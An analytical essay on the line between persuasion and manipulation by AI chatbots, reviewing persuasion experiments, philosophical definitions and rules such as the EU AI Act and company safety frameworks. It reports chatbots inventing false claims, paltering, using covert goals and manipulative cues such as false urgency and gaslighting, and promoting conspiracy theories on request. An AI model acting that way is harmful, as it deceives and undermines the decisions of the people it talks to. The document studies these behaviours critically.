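A persuader can give good reasons even when few facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that a chatbot reduced such beliefs soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Its strategies were noticeably different from DebunkBot's, but they were much more similar after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, when more information was available. Someone with no counterevidence can still honestly say that nobody yet knows what happened, which is a good reason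 not to be confident of a conspiracy.

### Facts by the dozen

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared several methods of persuasion on a much larger scale. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

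The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the most of any instruction. Telling chatbots to connect the issue to people's moral values worked worse than the basic instruction, and giving them personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

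Experiments with voters had similar results. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

However, checkable claims can still be false. An automated fact-checker, which agreed well with professionals, rated 81 percent of the claims in the British experiments as accurate. But for GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, only 62 percent of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Several other changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table shows the effects of four changes, with an asterisk where the effect could easily be due to chance.

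| Change to the chatbot | Effect on opinions (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Choosing the replies that another model predicted would persuade best | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training it on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.26* | +4.89 |
| Telling it to make up information instead of telling it to give facts | −0.73* | −2.51 |

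Telling a chatbot to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that false claims are a by-product of producing many claims, rather than what persuades people. But the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test would probably have missed a modest benefit from lying.

They also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them would be inaccurate. Someone who changed her mind after such a conversation might have reasoned well from what she heard, but six or seven of the claims would have been wrong. If nobody intended the errors, they are more like the misprinted leaflet that overstates a survival rate than the surgeon's invented deadline.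 A company that knows its chatbot makes these errors and uses it in a campaign anyway has less of an excuse.

### Faster than a champion debater

If the number of claims matters so much, chatbots should have an advantage over people because they can produce claims faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 text conversations. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved them by 4.6 points more.

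A typical debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the chatbots wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made a chatbot write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the chatbot did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Several things could explain why 37 claims persuade people more than 12. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one claim that matters to a particular listener. Or the listener may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, as students could have done in Chaiken's 1980 experiment with two or six arguments. In the first two cases the listener is responding to the reasons, and in the third mainly to how many there are. The AI experiment doesn't establish which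 explanation is right.

Listeners also did not seem to notice when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (correlation of 0.05). People's sense that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

This is compatible with Mercier and Sperber's view that listeners can tell strong arguments from weak ones. Someone chatting about rent control may correctly judge that a statistic supports the policy without being able to check the statistic. Her ability to evaluate arguments protects her from bad inferences much better than from invented evidence.

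The researchers also considered whether long, rapid messages simply leave people too little time to think of objections. If so, the chatbots' effect should have faded faster than that of the debaters and other human persuaders, because opinions people form without much thought tend to fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Both effects had mostly disappeared, but the chatbots' effect had lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

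In another experiment, a chatbot and professional canvassers tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The chatbot raised about 21 pence more per person than a conversation about something else did, and the canvassers raised about 7 pence more. The researchers had told the chatbot to explain what individual donations achieve. People rated the chatbot higher than the canvassers at stirring their emotions, but they also rated it higher on everything else, perhaps because it had convinced them. On Noggle's account, stirring a donor's emotions isn't manipulative as long as those emotions fit the facts about what her money can do.

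### The same method in reverse

Since people can't easily check facts during a conversation, a chatbot might be able to argue for a conspiracy theory as effectively as against one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it.

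The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. People also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as somewhat stronger than the arguments against them.

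Some results suggested that the better-supported side had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16 percent of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments in favour. In the last experiment, participants also wrote social media posts that they might share. After hearing arguments against a theory, far fewer were willing to post in favour of it, while arguments in favour had much less effect on posting. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately come to believe.

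When the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as effective at debunking them. Its arguments for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points, while its arguments against them lowered it by 11.0. Sometimes the chatbot set out to defend a theory and ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. Even when it did defend the theory, it was only about two-thirds as effective as without the instruction.

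Requiring both sides to tell the truth can keep the line between persuasion and manipulation neutral, since we can apply the requirement without first deciding whether a theory is correct. It constrains people defending a false theory more, because they have fewer accurate facts to use.

But truthful claims can also mislead. The chatbot still raised belief by 4.6 points when only about 6 percent of its claims were clearly false. Costello and colleagues suggest that it was paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. It could emphasize suspicious facts, leave out the context that explained them, and put true claims together to imply something false. Molly also paltered when she truthfully told Tom that Sue had only dated tall men.

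The final experiment used four newer models, which the researchers allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always promoted the theories when asked, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Between 41 and 89 percent of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. So whether a model will mislead people on request depends on how its developers have designed it as well as on how well it can argue.

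### Manipulative cues and changed minds

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation more directly than by counting false claims. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered public policies, investments or health supplements. About a third, the control group, read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy.

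For some participants, the researchers told the chatbot to use manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, exaggerated dangers, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. For the others, the chatbot had the same covert goal, but the researchers didn't tell it to use these cues and told it not to deceive people or invent information.

They then measured how often the chatbot used manipulative cues and, separately, how often people changed their minds or took the action it promoted. They counted cues only in the policy studies, where 30.3 percent of the chatbot's replies contained at least one when it was told to use them, and 8.8 percent when it wasn't. The table shows the percentage of people who switched from the other side to the favoured option, calculated from the published counts.

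| Subject | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and instructions to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Investments | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Health supplements | 46 | 41 | 55 |

On policy and investments, the chatbot persuaded more people than the cards did, but instructing it to manipulate made no significant difference to how many switched. On health, the chatbot did no better than the cards without that instruction, and people switched significantly more often with it. The instruction also helped the chatbot strengthen existing preferences about investments and health. In the policy studies, the instruction more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, which included signing a petition and donating money.

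Results varied by cue. People were less likely to change their minds when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't establish causation, since the chatbot may have appealed to guilt mostly when someone was already refusing to change their mind.

So we can't use the number of changed minds to measure how manipulative a chatbot is, or the number of manipulative cues to predict how many minds it will change. People can object to manipulation even when it changes no more minds than honest persuasion would. The small effect of manipulative cues therefore doesn't show that the line between persuasion and manipulation is unimportant, as a skeptic might claim. A hospital that forged its patients' signatures on consent forms might treat exactly as many patients as one that asked them,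 but people would still object to the forgery. Likewise, someone has grounds to complain about a chatbot that tries to make her doubt her own memory, even if the attempt fails.

The chatbot also hid its goal in both conditions, so the comparison isn't between manipulation and honest persuasion. In the policy studies, participants who talked to the chatbot that had no manipulative instructions rated it 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, although its task was to persuade them of one side. Susser and colleagues would probably call that hidden influence whether or not any reply contained a cue. The two groups may have changed their minds at similar rates partly because both thought they were getting impartial help.

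Deciding what counts as a cue is also difficult. An automated judge agreed with experts about 95 percent of the time on examples chosen to be clear, but with ordinary people only 57 percent of the time on a harder set. When experts labelled a few of the hard examples, they agreed with ordinary people slightly less often than chance. This fits Cohen's view that people agree about clear cases of manipulation and disagree about many others, although the researchers had deliberately made the second set difficult.

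### What listeners can't see

A skeptic could combine these findings into an argument:

1. Chatbots can persuade people of true and false conclusions by the same method, giving them a lot of apparent facts.
2. People usually can't tell during the conversation whether those facts are accurate.
3. So there is no real difference between honest and manipulative uses of the method.

The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good, at least for text conversations with paid volunteers. But the third step doesn't follow from them. Patients in a drug trial can't tell the drug from a sugar pill, and both groups may feel better, but the pills are still different. In these experiments, the researchers knew which chatbots they had told to mislead people and could check the claims afterwards.

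Measuring changes in opinion could not settle whether a principled line exists. If manipulative cues had doubled the number of people who switched sides, we would have learned that the cues were effective. But the researchers decided what to count as a cue before they began, so a skeptic could still say that their list was arbitrary. In fact, the cues often made little difference, but that doesn't show that the list was arbitrary either.

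Experiments can, however, test whether a belief survives once people learn how they came to have it, which matters to many defenders of the line. In the first conspiracy experiment, people who had heard arguments for a theory then learned that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, people whose chatbot had argued against a theory went on doubting the theory after the chatbot's false claims were corrected.

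We would expect this if the arguments against the theories had depended less on deception. But in the second conversation people got new evidence and also learned about the deception, so we can't tell which changed their minds. In a better test, researchers would tell people only what instructions the chatbot had received, then ask what they believed.

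## Whether the categories fit AI persuaders

When researchers have told a chatbot to mislead people, we can judge its messages partly by the researchers' aims. In ordinary use, there may be nobody whose aims settle whether a message is manipulative. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, imagines a political campaign that has a chatbot write an individual text message to each voter. Some of the messages may be false without anyone on the campaign's staff knowing or wanting it. A skeptic could therefore accept that persuasion differs from manipulation when people do the persuading, but deny that the distinction applies to AI.

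### A speaker without a view

Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. The political scientist Keith Dowding rules out reasons that the speaker doesn't accept herself. Both tests make sense for a surgeon who tells her patient, "The operation will help you sleep," because we can ask whether she believes it.

Suppose the hospital's chatbot tells the patient the same thing, but would have told her the opposite if she had worded her question differently. If the chatbot has no settled view about her sleep, it can't know that the reason is bad, so by Mills's test it never manipulates anyone. But it can't accept the reason either, so Dowding's test, taken literally, rules out everything it says. One test clears every chatbot and the other condemns every chatbot, whatever they tell people. (Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have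 beliefs or intentions at all, and even if they do, it is hard to find out which ones a particular system has.)

Habermas's account, on which honest speakers claim to mean what they say, has a similar problem. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that a chatbot can't make this claim because it has no inner states for its words to express. It would help somewhat if chatbots could show which training texts their statements came from, but on Monti's view they still wouldn't be communicating in Habermas's sense. And if a chatbot can't be sincere, it is unclear how it could be insincere, as Habermas's manipulators are.

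McKenna avoids these problems by treating AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio, and looking at the intentions of its "purveyors", who use it to persuade people. He adapts Mitchell and Douglas's definition to say that a purveyor rationally persuades someone by using the technology to give her reasons, intending her to change her mind because of them. This easily handles a fraudster who has a chatbot write messages from a child in distress. But purveyors may not know what reasons their chatbot is giving. McKenna suggests that it may be enough if they intend people to respond to some reasons or other. That seems too generous to a hospital that tells its chatbot to give patients good reasons but never checks whether it does, since its failure to check is the only reason it hasn't knowingly passed off bad reasons as good ones.

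Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes a similar case in which a website owner uses software that tries out several designs and automatically keeps the one that sells most. The winning design may work by tricking customers, though the owner only wanted an effective one.

We could stop requiring an intention. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines manipulation without one, and its examples include a chatbot that threatens to stop talking to someone unless she complies. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines deception without requiring intention, but concedes that its definition is broader than the ordinary one and that "incidental falsehoods" might be a better name for some cases. It also has a narrower category, strategic deception, for a system that misleads people selectively, depending on its rewards or instructions.

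We can test for strategic deception by changing a system's instructions, without deciding whether the system intends anything. Suppose the hospital's chatbot overstates survival rates only when its instructions mention the hospital's income. This pattern distinguishes the chatbot from a misprinted leaflet, even if the chatbot has no mind. So although Mills's and Dowding's tests fail for chatbots, a defender of the distinction can look for tests based on how a system behaves.

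### Arguments for hire

A chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong or that it is fine, depending on which you ask for. McKenna therefore compares AI persuaders to the sophists, whom he calls "arguers for hire". A human persuader has "skin in the game" because she is committed to the truth of what she says, or at least to seeming to believe it, while a chatbot is committed to neither. McKenna likens the chatbot's arguments to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Assuming that a chatbot has no attitudes at all, it is indifferent in a more literal sense than a human bullshitter.

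The defense lawyer's argument about distance was no worse because she would have argued for either side. The same reply applies to the skeptic, who may say that a system that will argue for anything is neither an honest advocate nor a manipulator. McKenna points out that having a stake isn't always a virtue, since it sometimes leads people to lie. He also sees nothing irrational in someone changing her mind after hearing good arguments for lower taxes from a chatbot.

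A chatbot's readiness to argue either side matters more when listeners have to take its word for something. If it will say "most economists support this" about whichever policy its user names, its claim is no evidence of what economists think. A voter who asked for one side can allow for this, as jurors do when they listen to a lawyer, but she can't if a company has secretly told the chatbot which side to take. This is a good reason to distrust some chatbots, but we would object on the same grounds to a human adviser who took secret payments.

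### Twenty to one

McKenna is more worried about who supplies the arguments. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all on their own. We depend on friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks to supply what he calls the "marketplace of arguments", and we hope it gives us a representative sample. AI threatens this because it can produce huge numbers of arguments in minutes, and because only a few companies can afford to build the leading systems. (The second reason is weaker since, as Tarsney notes, adapting an existing system is fairly cheap.) Even companies with good intentions could end up deciding which arguments most people hear.

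Suppose a city is about to vote on a tram line. There are 1,000 true considerations in favour and 1,000 against, all small, such as a few minutes saved on one journey or a few parking spaces lost on one street. They are independent, and each one in favour multiplies the odds that the tram is worth building by 1.1, while each one against divides them by 1.1. Someone who started with no opinion and learned all 2,000 would think the question evenly balanced.

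A construction company pays for chatbots that write up all 1,000 considerations in favour. The opponents are volunteers and write up only 50, so arguments for the tram outnumber those against it by twenty to one. A voter with no opinion reads 21 messages at random, and typically 20 are in favour and one is against. If she gives each its proper weight, the odds rise by a factor of 1.1¹⁹, or about 6.1, and she becomes 86 percent confident that the tram is worth building. More than a third of the voters who read 21 messages will see no argument against the tram, compared with fewer than one in a million if the supply were balanced.

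Nobody has lied to her, and each message can meet Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for rational persuasion. Yet she ends up far more confident than she would be if she knew all the facts. The skeptic concludes that the line between persuasion and manipulation is useless here, because every message counts as persuasion.

The ratio doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If there were really twenty times as many good considerations for the tram, twenty to one would be a fair sample. McKenna admits that people who disagree about a question will usually disagree about which sample is fair too. Wealthy campaigns also outspent volunteers long before AI. But the example is a good test for new definitions, especially if we vary how the imbalance comes about:

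- **The open campaign:** The company sends its messages under its own name, and voters know that it wants the contract.
- **The bribed adviser:** The company secretly pays the makers of a popular chatbot, which then gives twenty arguments for the tram and one against to anyone who asks how to vote.
- **The thousand residents:** There is no company, but 1,000 residents who like the tram each ask a chatbot for an argument and post it, while few opponents bother.

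### Influence that disregards reasons

Klenk defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person it affects. The aim can be a function rather than anyone's intention, and machines and even simple tools have functions. For example, a video site's recommendations may function to keep people watching. If revealing reasons isn't their function, they are manipulative on Klenk's view, whether or not anybody meant to manipulate the viewers. The same goes for the web design that software chose because it sold the most.

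Klenk suggests detecting this indifference by comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. An adviser with that aim would have mentioned about as many reasons against the tram as for it, so the bribed adviser clearly fails. The open campaign also fails if we compare its whole output, but it may pass if we compare its messages one at a time, because any one of them could have come from someone trying to reveal reasons. Judging whole outputs seems better, but the defense lawyer would then seem to fail too, because she mentions only the reasons that help her client. The account doesn't cover the thousand residents taken together, because their posts have no common aim or function.

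Klenk worries that all generative AI might count as manipulative under his definition, which would then be useless for telling legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. A chatbot whose function is to predict text or please its users doesn't obviously have the function of revealing reasons, even when it gives very good ones. He thinks the definition needs a fuller account of what revealing reasons involves.

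### What an informed voter would think

Tarsney judges a statement by its effect on the audience, not by the speaker's aims. He calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs about a question further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the available relevant information and enough time to think. He calls it manipulative if it tends to move their choices further from those they would endorse under the same conditions. He doesn't assume that people in these conditions reason well, because he wants a standard that we could test on real people and that doesn't let developers decide what everyone ought to believe.

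This handles the imbalance well in one respect. The 21 messages move the voter from 50 percent to 86, but she would be at 50 if she had seen everything, so they mislead her whether they come from the company, the adviser or the residents. Tarsney allows a statement to be any length, though posts by many strangers are hard to count as a single statement.

However, a single true argument moves the same voter from 50 to 52 percent, which is also further from where she would be if she had seen everything. By Tarsney's definition, a chatbot that mentions one real advantage of the tram has slightly deceived her. He might accept this, since he is proposing a stricter standard for AI than we apply to people, but it would be odd to forbid a chatbot from mentioning a real advantage.

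Now take a voter who has heard 15 of the considerations against the tram and none in favour, which leaves her only 19 percent confident that it is worth building. She too would be at 50 percent if she had seen everything. If the same 21 messages are all new to her, they take her to 59 percent, which is closer to 50 than 19 is, so they don't deceive her. Tarsney can reply that what matters is how a statement *tends* to affect people, but then whether the company deceives the city depends on how many voters had already heard mostly the case against the tram.

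The definition also depends on what information is available, which for Tarsney means things like records on the public internet. An informed voter would see the 950 missing considerations against the tram if traffic surveys and parking records contain them. But if nobody has recorded them, even the informed voter sees 1,000 considerations for the tram and 50 against, so the imbalance distorts the standard we were using to measure it.

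Tarsney considers only the beliefs and choices people end up with, so he has trouble with benevolent lies. When Irving falsely tells Tonya that her abusive partner has moved abroad, he deceives her about where the partner is. But on Tarsney's definition, he doesn't manipulate her choice if she would have stayed away even if she had thought it over knowing all the facts.

### A list of techniques

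In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on how a chatbot persuades. They call its output manipulative if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade someone's decision-making. They also list mechanisms of persuasion, from politeness and flattery to fake expertise, gaslighting and threats. We can look for many of these in a transcript without asking what the chatbot intends. They think some carry more risk than others, with deception high, for example, and tailoring an argument to the listener low.

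One item on the list is cherry-picking, which means leaving out relevant information or sharing it selectively. This describes the bribed adviser exactly, but it helps less with the open campaign. A message saying that the tram would save commuters five minutes leaves out 1,999 other considerations, but so would any message short enough to read, and we need a further principle to decide which omissions matter. None of the thousand residents cherry-picked anything, since each posted the only argument she had. El-Sayed and colleagues call their list a starting point, but a longer list wouldn't cover the residents' posts, because each is what an honest person might write.

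Klenk doubts more generally that influence can be judged by its wording. The same words reminding someone of a promise can be part of a guilt trip or perfectly fair.

### Hard to apply, or wrong in principle

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), mostly describes practical difficulties. Monitoring chatbots for manipulation requires a definition of manipulation and access to what the chatbots write. Measures against manipulation are also likely to restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. Training chatbots to be truthful or to promote people's autonomy would require defining truthfulness and autonomy, which are also contested concepts.

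A coherent distinction can still be hard to apply. A tax inspector may be unable to tell whether a payment was a gift or a bribe because she lacks evidence of why someone made it. We can find out which difficulties are of this kind by supposing we had complete records of who paid for each message, what instructions each chatbot had and what each voter read. These records would settle the case of the bribed adviser, which is easy to classify once detected, because someone secretly paid to slant the advice that voters asked for. The lawyer who wanted her client to go to trial did much the same thing to one person.

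People who had read all the records could still disagree about whether the open campaign was manipulative or merely unfair. McKenna expects many such disputes to be political. He imagines health officials using chatbots to encourage vaccination, under rules that everyone has accepted in the abstract. People who distrust the vaccine will still deny that the officials are following the rules, for instance because they don't think the chatbots' claims are true. This is a serious problem for any rule about persuasion, but it would arise just as easily if the officials wrote the messages themselves.

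In the case of the thousand residents, the records would show that nobody manipulated anybody, but the voters would be as badly informed as if they had all consulted the bribed adviser. The word "manipulation" doesn't fit because it describes something one party does to another, and nobody arranged this imbalance. The distinction between manipulation and persuasion still holds, but punishing only manipulators would not prevent imbalances like this one.

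## Rules for persuasive AI, with the line and without it

The European Union bans some manipulation by AI systems, and companies such as Google and OpenAI have their own rules about it. Anyone who enforces such a rule has to tell manipulation from acceptable persuasion. Lawmakers could instead adopt rules for persuasive AI that don't seem to need the distinction, such as requiring campaigns to disclose who pays for their chatbots.

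Suppose Ruiz is running for mayor, and her campaign pays for a chatbot that discusses the election with anyone who visits its website. Everything it tells voters is true and relevant, but all of it favours Ruiz. It mentions that she balanced the city's budget as treasurer but not that she closed two libraries to do it. The website doesn't say who pays for the chatbot unless the law requires it to.

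### Method and harm in the European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, forbids companies to sell or use an AI system that uses one of the methods in the table below and has the effects and causes the harm listed there. Distorting behaviour counts whether it is the system's objective or only its result, and the harm need only be reasonably likely.

| Words of the ban | What they describe |
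|---|---|
| "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" | Method |
| "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Method |
| "materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group of persons" | Effect on behaviour |
| "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | Effect on thinking |
| "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" | Effect on the decision |
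| "significant harm" to that person or to others | Harm |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest official interpretation of these words. The guidelines aren't binding, as Pingen notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

The Act doesn't define any of the methods. Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, are fairly easy to recognize, but manipulative techniques are harder. The European Commission describes them as aiming to influence behaviour in a way that undermines people's autonomy and free choice, but a regulator who doesn't know which influences are manipulative may not know which ones undermine autonomy either. Critics raised similar problems while the law was still a draft. *Strengthening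 the EU AI Act* (2023) says that the draft's core concepts were unclear, and that the latest amendments mentioned "personality traits" six times without defining them.

Even the preamble to the European Union's AI Act doesn't treat persuasion and manipulation as opposites. In Recital 29, manipulative techniques can "persuade persons to engage in unwanted behaviours".

The Commission says the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". A chatbot can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they led to better ratings during training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban the same way. However, the Commission excludes manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions, and it may excuse invented facts on similar grounds. A regulator can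 therefore often look at what the company did to prevent manipulation instead of asking what the chatbot intended.

The words about effects don't distinguish manipulation from persuasion very well. Anyone who changes her mind because of a good argument makes a decision she would not otherwise have made. "Distorting" and "impairing" exclude good arguments, but only because they presuppose a standard for undistorted thinking. The Commission suggests borrowing one from consumer law, where the test is how a practice would affect an average person who is reasonably well informed and observant. The Commission adds that even accurate information can mislead such a person if a trader presents it in the wrong way. This gives courts a starting point, but they still have to decide how seriously a reasonable person would take the facts.

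The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases that would otherwise raise these questions. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission doesn't consider this likely to cause significant harm, because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. If the same techniques led people to exercise dangerously, the chatbot could fall under the ban. The law therefore permits some manipulation, including hidden manipulation, and a company can't tell whether its method is legal without considering the method's likely effects.

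Ruiz's chatbot is probably legal under Article 5(1)(a). A regulator might argue that leaving out the libraries is misleading, but the regulator would also have to show significant harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and a vote for Ruiz is none of these. It also mentions broader harms to society, but mainly as harms that can accompany harm to individuals. So the regulator can leave the chatbot alone without deciding whether it manipulates voters.

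### Lawful persuasion

The Commission also tries to draw the line directly, since the ban doesn't cover what it calls lawful persuasion. It lets persuaders appeal to emotions as well as reason, which avoids the ubiquity objection. It then uses four main tests.

The first is openness. In the Commission's view, manipulation is usually covert, while a persuasive AI system explains its objectives and gives people accurate information that helps them choose. But the ban also covers manipulative techniques that people notice and can't resist, which could include the relentless nagging that Susser and colleagues had trouble classifying.

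The second test is whose interests the influence serves. Manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, whereas persuasion is supposed to benefit both people. But a dealer who truthfully describes a car is persuading his customer even if she would be better off with a bicycle. When Irving keeps Tonya away from an abusive partner by lying to her, the influence serves her interests but isn't open.

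The third test is consent. A language course may use subliminal techniques if students know about them and freely agree. This exception is plausible, like the one for boxers who agree to be hit.

Finally, the Commission thinks a practice is more likely to be lawful persuasion if it complies with other laws, such as those on data protection. This would be circular as a definition of persuasion, but it is useful advice for a company because data protection law specifies fairly precisely what to disclose and when to ask for consent.

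The tests give the same result in the Commission's clearest examples. A shop that secretly reads customers' emotions to raise prices when they are most likely to buy acts covertly, serves its own interests and hasn't asked for consent. The results differ for Ruiz's chatbot, because its facts are accurate and electing Ruiz might benefit the voters, but it doesn't reveal its objective.

National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly. No authority appears to have announced a fine for AI manipulation so far.

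### Codes and company thresholds

The AI Act also has rules for companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the EU published a code of practice to help them comply. The European Commission explains that the code is voluntary, though companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act. The code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

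CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that a company must always assess under that chapter: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it and assess it again. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It lists persuasion as a way of doing this, alongside deception and personalized targeting, so the description relies on the word "distorting" to exclude honest campaigns. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that companies were still discussing how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios when a group of signatories met.

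In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company took precautions. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

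"Manipulative" is the only word in Google's definition that concerns how a model changes people's minds. Without it, a model would still have to change many people's minds and contribute to severe harm to reach the level. A model that reaches the level may need safeguards, such as monitoring or checks on users' identities, before Google releases it. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may also take that into account, since its own release would then add less risk.

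A separate post, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), does describe methods. It defines beneficial persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. Each definition requires both a method and a result, so neither covers a case that has only one of them. Two examples that fit neither definition are a frightening exaggeration that gets someone to see a doctor in time, and Ruiz's chatbot, which uses facts to win votes rather than to help each voter choose well.

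OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. Its highest threshold for persuasion was a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would handle the risk by other means, including restricting political campaigning and lobbying and investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer assess this risk before releasing its models.

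OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Experiments with chatbots show that persuasion is measurable, but one could argue that it does its damage slowly and that most of its effects fade. A critic could answer that an election result stands even if voters change their minds a month later. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, said he was "definitely not okay" with the change, and objected that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion as a subject for research.

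OpenAI still draws a line between persuasion and manipulation in its other rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, allowed general political persuasion but not content designed to manipulate the views of particular people or groups. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, its five central values now include human agency, and models should help users make their own decisions, though OpenAI admits that current models don't fully live up to this. The company is also rewriting its safety framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (August 2026), so its treatment of persuasion may change again.

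### Sunstein's right against manipulation

In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein goes further than these rules and defends a general right not to be manipulated. He thinks of manipulation roughly as trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity to reflect and choose. The moral right would hold against governments as well as companies. It would apply even when a health department tricks people into a good decision, because he thinks the department usually knows less about their lives than they do.

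Sunstein is more cautious about making this a legal right. He worries that a law against all manipulation would be vague and too broad, just as a law against all unkindness would be. He suggests starting with specific practices that take people's money or time without their real consent, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

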